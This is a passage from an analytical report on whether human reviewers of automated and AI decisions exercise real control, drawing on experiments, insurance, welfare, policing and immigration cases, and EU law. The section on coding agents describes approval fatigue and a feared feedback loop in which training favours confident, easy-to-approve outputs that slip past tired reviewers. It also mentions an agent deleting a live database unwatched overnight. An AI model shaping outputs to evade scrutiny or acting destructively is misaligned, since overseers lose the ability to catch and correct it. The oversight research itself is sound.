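Feier and colleagues found that decision-makers were about 44 cents better off if a machine had failed on their behalf than if they had failed themselves. Delegating to a person gave no clear protection. However, they tested each group separately and did not report testing whether the gain was larger with a machine than with a person, so the evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks. Participants also did not delegate significantly more often to the machine (56%) than to a person (46%), so they may not have expected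 to be treated more leniently when a machine failed.

The nearest business equivalent is a manager who lets software decide. If such managers are treated more leniently, a firm worried about blame has some reason to take people out of the loop. But Feier and colleagues also cite experiments by Hill and by Oexl and Grossman in which people shifted blame to a human intermediary who had no real power. A reviewer with nominal control is in the same position, which gives a firm a reason to keep such a reviewer.

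*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that people blame organisations heavily for what their AI does. In one study, 209 Americans read about a company whose AI had rejected a woman for a software job. In another, 406 read about a hospital whose AI had classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. Depending on the version, the AI gave no reason, an ordinary reason, or the reason that she was a woman. In the hospital story, she either received medication or died. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its deployer deserved, from 0 to 6.

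The table shows how strongly each detail affected blame, measured by partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in people's ratings that a detail explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other details. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Detail that varied | Blame on the AI | Blame on the developer | Blame on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's reason, hiring | 0.01 (within chance) | 0.17 | 0.08 |
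| AI's reason, hospital | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Whether the patient died | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A sexist reason from the AI mainly increased blame on the developer, and a death mainly increased blame on the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people assign blame partly according to control, since a developer can shape the AI's reasons and a hospital decides whether to use the AI. An ordinary explanation did not shift blame towards the people responsible for the system, although some advocates of explainable AI hope that it will.

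These results don't necessarily conflict with the leniency in the puzzle experiment, because the two studies made different comparisons. Lima and colleagues never described the same harm with a human decision-maker, so they could not test whether using an AI reduced the blame on the company. People may blame the company a great deal and still blame it less than if a manager had rejected the applicant. The stories also included no employee who had approved the AI's decision, so they don't show how much blame such a person would have drawn away from the company.

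### Mock jurors and doctors

In a mock-jury study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead brought no similar protection.

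Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In a version about a brain bleed, about half sided with the patient if an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did if the AI had spotted it. Compared with using no AI, agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist no clear protection, but disagreeing with it made participants more likely to side with the patient. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

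The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but the versions differed in whether an AI had contradicted her. A doctor who knows the results has a reason to go along with an AI's warning even when she thinks it is wrong. However, the participants read short written cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the verdict.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the system and the company behind it. Ben Green has similarly argued that requiring human oversight can shift accountability from institutions to front-line staff.

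The term fits only people who had little control, since someone who had real control and misused it may deserve the blame. The captain of the USS John S. McCain, the destroyer with the confusing steering controls, fits better than most. Two road deaths are harder to classify.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone and looking down just before the crash.

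Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The full term would have ended in July 2026. Completing probation would allow the court to reclassify her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had working brakes and could have watched the road. But Uber had designed her job, which was to sit for hours watching a car in which she rarely had to intervene. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* reports that federal investigators named the company's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. They also criticised Arizona's supervision of such tests and mentioned that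 Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk. Vasquez was at fault, but organisations that were also at fault faced no prosecution. Elish's idea therefore describes how criminal punishment was distributed better than it describes Vasquez's control.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it when the car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood nearby. She was killed and he was severely injured.

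Tesla blamed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the same defence had succeeded in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. But here the victims were bystanders, who argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane.

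In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, gives the compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = about $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains.

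The verdict may not stand. A federal judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), but Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla. In its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), it argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

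The verdict counts against a strong version of Elish's thesis, in which the nearest person shields the company. The jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault, but Tesla still faced an award of nearly $243 million. The verdict is consistent with a weaker version, that people near the machine tend to take more than their share of the blame. It can't confirm that version, because McGee had a great deal of control and 67% may be fair, or even low.

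A human in the loop may protect a company from prosecution more than from a lawsuit. A civil jury in Florida can divide fault by percentage, and victims have good reason to pursue a company that can pay. The prosecutors in Tempe, however, had to decide separately whether each party had committed a crime.

Tesla has since settled other cases before trial, including one over a driver who died in 2023 when his car hit a parked fire engine while Autopilot was on. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company settled confidentially in September 2026, after the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Settled cases don't show how other juries would divide the blame. But if companies come to expect divided fault, a human signature will be worth less to them, and V will fall.

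### When liability makes a reviewer careful

Defenders of personal liability argue that a reviewer with something to lose will check more carefully. This is plausible, but it depends on what she can do about an error. Suppose that

- r is the chance that the machine's output contains a harmful error
- d is the chance that she finds the error if she checks
- L is what it costs her personally if the error goes out under her name
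- k is what it costs her to stop an output that really is wrong, for example in missed targets or an angry manager
- c is the cost of checking, in time and effort

If she would otherwise sign without looking, checking benefits her only if

r × d × (L − k) > c

Suppose 1% of the decisions a person signs are wrong, each wrong one she signs costs her £10,000, and checking a decision costs her £15. If she finds half of the errors when she checks, and refusing to sign a wrong decision costs her £2,000, checking saves her £40 on average. That is more than £15, so she checks. If the screen shows so little that she finds only a tenth of the errors, checking saves her only £8, so she signs without looking. She also signs without looking if she can find half of the errors but her manager makes each refusal cost her £9,000, because checking then saves her only £5.

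Liability therefore makes reviewers more careful only if they can detect errors and aren't penalised for justified refusals to sign. Otherwise, raising L may lead them to refuse needlessly. In the example, each signature the reviewer gives without checking carries an expected loss of £100. If a needless refusal costs her less than that, she can protect herself by refusing everything. An employer has to protect justified refusals while still penalising needless ones.

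Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for the same miss when an AI had contradicted her. If real juries do the same, human reviewers will have a legal incentive to agree with the AI as well as to be careful. Courts could weaken that incentive by considering what the reviewer checked and could have known, as well as whether she followed the AI.

Even the right conditions may not keep a reviewer attentive. Vasquez could see the road, had the authority to brake, and risked prison if she killed someone. She still didn't keep her attention on the road, perhaps because the car had driven safely so often that a crash seemed unlikely. A reviewer who believes that r is close to zero will see little reason to check, however large L is.

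## Reviewers at work: how often they disagree and how long they take

Three figures show whether reviewers really check a machine's output: how often they disagree with it, how long they spend on each case and how much work disagreeing creates for them. Few organisations publish these figures. Most of the known ones come from journalists and campaigners, who investigate systems they already suspect, so the cases below show what can happen but not how common it is.

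### About a second per claim at Cigna

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's doctors had signed the denial letter. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that the same doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

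Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. An algorithm flagged claims that didn't match the list, and former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

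That adds up to about 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors could have reviewed a few claims carefully, but if they had spent a minute on one claim in every hundred, they would have had only 0.6 seconds for each of the others.

The company's records count denials, so they can't be used to work out how often a doctor let a flagged claim through. But the reviews took about a second, which is too short to read a medical record, so the doctors could not have caught errors that required looking at the patient's history.

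Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that having doctors review them would mean hiring many more doctors. He defended the list as a way to identify care that patients did not need.

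Careful review is useful because the list can be wrong, as it was about van Terheyden. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX denial, so it would hear about few of its mistakes.

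ProPublica reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. The committee's chair noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Cigna or an outside reviewer therefore reversed about 16% of these refusals. The true error rate could be higher, since most people never appealed, but it is probably well below 80%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. These refusals were separate from the PXDX denials. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members in California sued over PXDX the same year, arguing that the company had broken a state rule requiring a thorough and fair review.

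### Twenty seconds for a bombing target

In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about the Israeli army's Lavender system, which the officers said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They said they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

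The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

The officers spoke anonymously and gave the 20-second figure from memory, whereas Cigna's 1.2 seconds comes from company records. If the officers' account is accurate, what they checked matters as much as how long they took. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system has picked out a woman, but it cannot distinguish a militant from a male civilian.

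### What an override rate proves

Override rates are easier to collect than review times, and harder to interpret. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 300 errors. If reviewers override 60 decisions, they have caught at most 60 of the 300, or a fifth, and they have caught that many only if every override was right. In general,

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

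A low override rate can therefore prove that reviewers miss most errors, but only if the error rate is known. If the machine had made only 50 errors, the same 60 overrides could have caught them all.

A high override rate shows that review helps only if the overrides are correct, because overriding a correct decision creates a new error. Each row of the table shows a possible result for the machine with 300 errors.

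| Overrides | Right | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 300 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 20% | 240 |
| 60 | 15 | 45 | 5% | 330 |
| 600 | 270 | 330 | 90% | 360 |
| 600 | 30 | 570 | 10% | 840 |

The reviewers who catch 90% of the errors still leave more wrong decisions than there would be without review, because they overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. A benefits office might accept this if it meant making 330 needless payments to avoid 270 wrongful refusals.

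In a well-known Polish case, staff rarely overruled a computer. From 2014, job centres used it to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The government presented the profile as advice and left the final decision to staff, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that staff changed it in only 0.58% of cases. If one profile in 20 was wrong, they corrected at most 12% of the errors. Without a measured error rate, however, it is possible that the profiles were nearly always right. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out what data it used. The government dropped the scheme the following year.

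In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish research group, found that officers kept the system's rating in 95% of cases. Spanish officials have said they train officers to overrule it when the evidence warrants it. Officers can raise a rating but not lower it, so they can correct only underestimates of the danger. There is a good reason for this rule, because underestimates can cost lives. In 2025 Spain introduced a revised version without the lowest of the old ratings.

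High agreement in both countries also has an innocent explanation, which is that the computer works out its result from answers the clerk or officer enters, so the result already reflects some of their judgment. Cigna's doctors provided no such input.

### When disagreeing takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Officials accept or reject each recommendation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

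The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. It added that IPIC applies fixed business rules and is not an automated decision-making tool.

Even without such a target, staff may lean towards accepting recommendations. Suppose an official has ten minutes for each case, and writing an explanation for a rejection takes fifteen. Each rejection then puts her one and a half cases behind, so if she has only a slight doubt about a recommendation, accepting it is easier.

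In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses when it reviews whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls the unequal paperwork a "design nudge". It adds that reviewers of the GPS tags can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and that an automatic "harm score" sets how long someone must wear a tag. Privacy International also reports that, according to lawyers for some of the people affected, officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. The design allows this, but the lawyers' accounts don't show how often officials accept a bad recommendation, and neither Privacy International nor the Home Office gives an acceptance rate. The Home Office has kept IPIC, which Chiusi (2026) lists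 among the immigration service's AI systems in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group.

Reviewers who disagree with a system may also have little power to correct it. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns a different Home Office system, a border watch list called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. When Helios replaced it in October 2024, its users could not amend records, and the Home Office gave them no proper way to report errors. It also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. Because of the errors, officers wrongly detained people for extra checks.

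Caseworkers in one Dutch city may face a milder version of the Home Office's paperwork problem. They use a program called Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises whether an applicant qualifies. The city states in its public register of algorithms that a caseworker always makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and campaign groups what the register left out. One campaigner said the register could not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, for example, and have to justify any departure from Avola's advice in a report that quality assurance staff would check.

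The "perhaps" is necessary because none of the eight was a caseworker, and the researchers did not measure how often caseworkers disagreed with Avola. Their firmer finding came from the city's assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they happened but were too marginal to quantify. Without an error rate, the city could not tell whether caseworkers were catching Avola's mistakes, even if it had a complete record of their overrides.

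If the bail judges and hiring managers had been required to justify their overrides, they might have made fewer weak ones. That requirement could also discourage good overrides, so an employer could ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances too. Staff could then no longer count on avoiding the paperwork by agreeing with the recommendation, and the employer would learn whether they had read the file.

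### Approving an AI agent's actions

Millions of people have recently become reviewers by using AI agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask the user's permission before each one. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long did this by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the rival coding tool Cursor, report the same problem.

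Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If fewer than 3% are dangerous, users could reject every dangerous command and still approve 97% of requests.

Anthropic therefore tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automatic check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest through.

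| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode. The share the testers caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

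Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers with files at risk. The comparison also omits how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, though a reviewer's job includes letting those through. Still, the gap is very large, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

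### Watching instead of approving

A low rejection rate may also mean that people are overseeing the agent in some other way. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge than a single command and contains more of the choices a user cares about, so focusing on plans could be a sensible use of limited attention.

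*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%, even though the experienced users more often let it work without asking permission. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand (being in the loop) to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting (being on the loop).

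The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate nearly doubles but still leaves about 91 turns in 100 without an interruption. An interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because nobody knows how many of those turns needed interrupting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

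Monitoring works only while someone is watching. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents run for hours, and one of its customers, the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning. Reviewing the work in the morning may be enough for draft code, which an engineer can throw away, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a live database during the night.

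Better evidence on this kind of oversight is scarce. Most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how software developers oversee agents in their daily work.

### Does overseeing an agent wear away the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare emergency the machine can't handle. A programmer who approves an agent's code all day, for example, may gradually become worse at spotting its flaws.

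Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could also affect how the agent behaves. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval, and a tired user may approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans that are easy to approve without checking, which would further weaken the next user's review.

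This position paper has stronger evidence for some steps than for others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention, but it happened within a single session, so fatigue or habit is a better explanation than lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about skill largely on research in other fields and on programmers' own accounts. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that programmers get worse at checking code. The feedback loop is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured in a deployed agent.

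Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent acts instead of returning results for the user to judge, and its user has to follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because using them takes the same attention and knowledge that reliance on agents may erode. Experienced developers, for instance, tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes the tests. The many rejected plans are therefore reassuring only if the agent follows the plan that the user accepted.

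They recommend that employers measure oversight as well as require it. An employer could check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers still ask for more information when more is at stake, and whether they catch known errors planted among the agent's outputs. Employers could also rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They also propose making people record their own view before they see the agent's, but this did not help the doctors in the heart-sound trial.

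Mitchell and colleagues accept that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. If an employer tracks how long a reviewer spends on each case, she can leave the file open without reading it. A test with planted errors is harder to cheat, because she has to find them.

### Cigna's doctors and Claude Code's users on the checklist

The five-point checklist for human control gives quite different results for the doctors who signed Cigna's denials and the people who approved Claude Code's commands one by one.

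| | Cigna's doctors | Claude Code's users |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No: former employees say they did not see patient records | Mostly: they can read the command, but may not know why the agent chose it |
| Competence | Medical training, but no chance to use it | Varies; weaker in a programming language they don't know |
| Time | No: 1.2 seconds per claim | No fixed limit, but dozens or hundreds of requests a day |
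| Authority | On paper; how often they let a flagged claim through is unknown | Yes: a refusal stops the command |
| Incentive | Poor: a monthly scorecard showed how fast they cleared cases | Mixed: they suffer if their files are lost, but every check delays their own work |

The doctors clearly lacked the information and time they needed, so their control was nominal, however good their medical judgment. More time alone would not have helped much, because they still would not have had the patient's history. To give them meaningful control, the company would have had to give them access to the files, pay for the extra hours and stop scoring them on speed.

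Claude Code's users have real power over each command, and nobody hides the facts from them, but by the hundredth request of the day they are not alert enough to use that power. Asking them only about actions they could not undo would probably help more than reminding them again to read carefully.

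## What existing laws count as human involvement

The wording of the law determines whether a signature that takes about a second, like those on Cigna's denials, counts as a review. Most laws on automated decisions address the question in a phrase or two, and courts and regulators have had to work out the rest.

### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without human intervention.

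An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person. If an employee takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the organisation needs neither an exception nor a procedure for contesting the result. Suppose a bank decides 100,000 loan applications a year and can use its model in one of three ways:

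- The model decides alone, and 2% of applicants ask for a human review that takes half an hour. The reviews take 1,000 hours.
- An employee spends ten minutes on every application, which takes nearly 17,000 hours.
- An employee spends five seconds on every application, which takes about 140 hours.

The third option is the cheapest, and it also avoids Article 22 if nobody challenges it. In guidelines they finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time for a review.

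### A credit score that was already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency explained only its general method. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

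The court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to the refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision itself, the applicant would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because the bank did not know the details.

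A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk sign the refusals. At the German banks with traffic light systems, a red light that front-line staff can't change looks much like SCHUFA's score. A yellow light, which sends the application to an analyst, looks more like a human decision.

The court did not say how much reliance is "strong". Lenders in the SCHUFA case almost always followed a poor score, but the ruling leaves unclear whether a bank whose analysts depart from the score one time in ten also relies on it strongly. Agreement rates are as ambiguous here as they were in Poland's job centres, so a bank that wants to prove its analysts really decide needs records of what they checked.

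In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) link the SCHUFA judgment to a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, and read both as treating human intervention as part of a fair decision. In the passenger case, the court required staff to check each automated match individually, using objective criteria, before the authorities acted on it. Most of the matches in 2018 and 2019 had turned out to be wrong when someone checked them. These reviewers clearly affected the outcome, but no one could show that Cigna's reviewers did.

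### Uber's reviewers

Uber has lost two important cases in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, over how it blocks drivers' accounts. Drivers from Britain and Portugal brought the first case after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber replied that a specialist team reviewed signs of fraud before blocking anyone. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it in April 2023, finding that the team's role had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not produced enough evidence of what the team did or how well qualified its members were.

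The two courts considered the same team under the same article and differed mainly in how much proof they required that the team's work mattered. A company in Uber's position therefore needs both reviewers and evidence that their reviews matter.

The second case ended in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). It began with a complaint to CNIL, the French regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had temporarily blocked accounts on suspicion of fraud, and had blocked drivers with low customer ratings temporarily or permanently. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

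*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) adds that the authority found a separate breach because Uber had not told drivers the decisions were automated. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber is appealing, and says people now take part in the decisions and drivers can challenge them.

The fine makes full automation look expensive, but Uber had no reviewer in these decisions, so the fine is weak evidence of how the authority would treat a token reviewer. The 2023 ruling is better evidence of that.

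Hennis also points out that the GDPR duty falls on whichever organisation makes the decision about the person. A bank that buys its model can have the supplier test and document it, but must provide the human involvement itself.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead applies its main duties to "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

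Adding a person does not remove these duties. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk. A provider, the company that develops the system, cannot exempt it "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The provider can seek an exemption if the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improves something a person has already finished. The amount of work people do may help to prove that a system meets one of these conditions, but a system that profiles individuals can never qualify.

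The baker whose bank misread her temporary closure might get no help from these rules even if she lived in the EU, because the bank used only her shop's monthly takings. The draft counts sole traders as natural persons, and systems that score their credit are normally high-risk. But in one of the draft's examples, a system that scores a small-business owner using only business data does not count as evaluating a natural person.

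Where a system is high-risk, the Act splits the work of oversight between two organisations. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the provider's part. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, it must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
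- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply to some of the decisions with the most serious consequences.

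The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also use the system as instructed, monitor its operation, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If the system makes or assists decisions about people in the listed areas, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system.

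Together, the two articles cover more of the checklist than Article 22 of the GDPR. The official with the GPS tags, who can only accept or reject a recommendation, would have the power to reject a wrong one. She would also have to receive training and output she could interpret. But the duty to monitor covers the system, not the person overseeing it. Neither article requires the deployer to find out how many errors its staff catch, so staff could have every power on the list and still approve every recommendation.

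Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A court may one day read "necessary support" to include enough time for each case, but the text does not include this. Corrêa and colleagues find that the Act only partly supports fair decisions, for reasons that include its lack of organisational rules and of any rule on how long oversight should last.

### Automation bias becomes a legal term

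In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier examine the Act's reference to automation bias. To their knowledge, it is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, although overseers may just as easily distrust a system that works well. The reference was already in the Commission's first draft in April 2021, and the records of the negotiations contain no explanation of why lawmakers singled out this bias.

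Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but research links the bias to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to account for their decisions, as well as to screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the other factors. A bank could buy a system that warns clearly about over-reliance and still give each officer 400 files a day.

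A provider may also decide that giving the warning is enough to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier think the article should require measures that actually make over-reliance less likely, but it only requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware". Most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice that the AI was failing, which gives some reason to doubt that a warning would be enough. Review by professionals also didn't stop discrimination in the European Commission's own experiment on hiring and lending.

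A provider that takes the duty seriously might design the system to express doubt about its outputs so that overseers correct it more often, which could lead them to correct it when it is right. The deployer would pay for these needless corrections, and some would harm the people the decisions are about. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred human errors to a shift of power towards machines.

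The duty will be hard to enforce. One accepted error does not prove automation bias, since a careful person also accepts some errors. A regulator would need to review many decisions by the same people and have some way of knowing which were right. Nobody may ever know whether it was right to refuse a loan or detain a defendant.

### A late start and missing guidance

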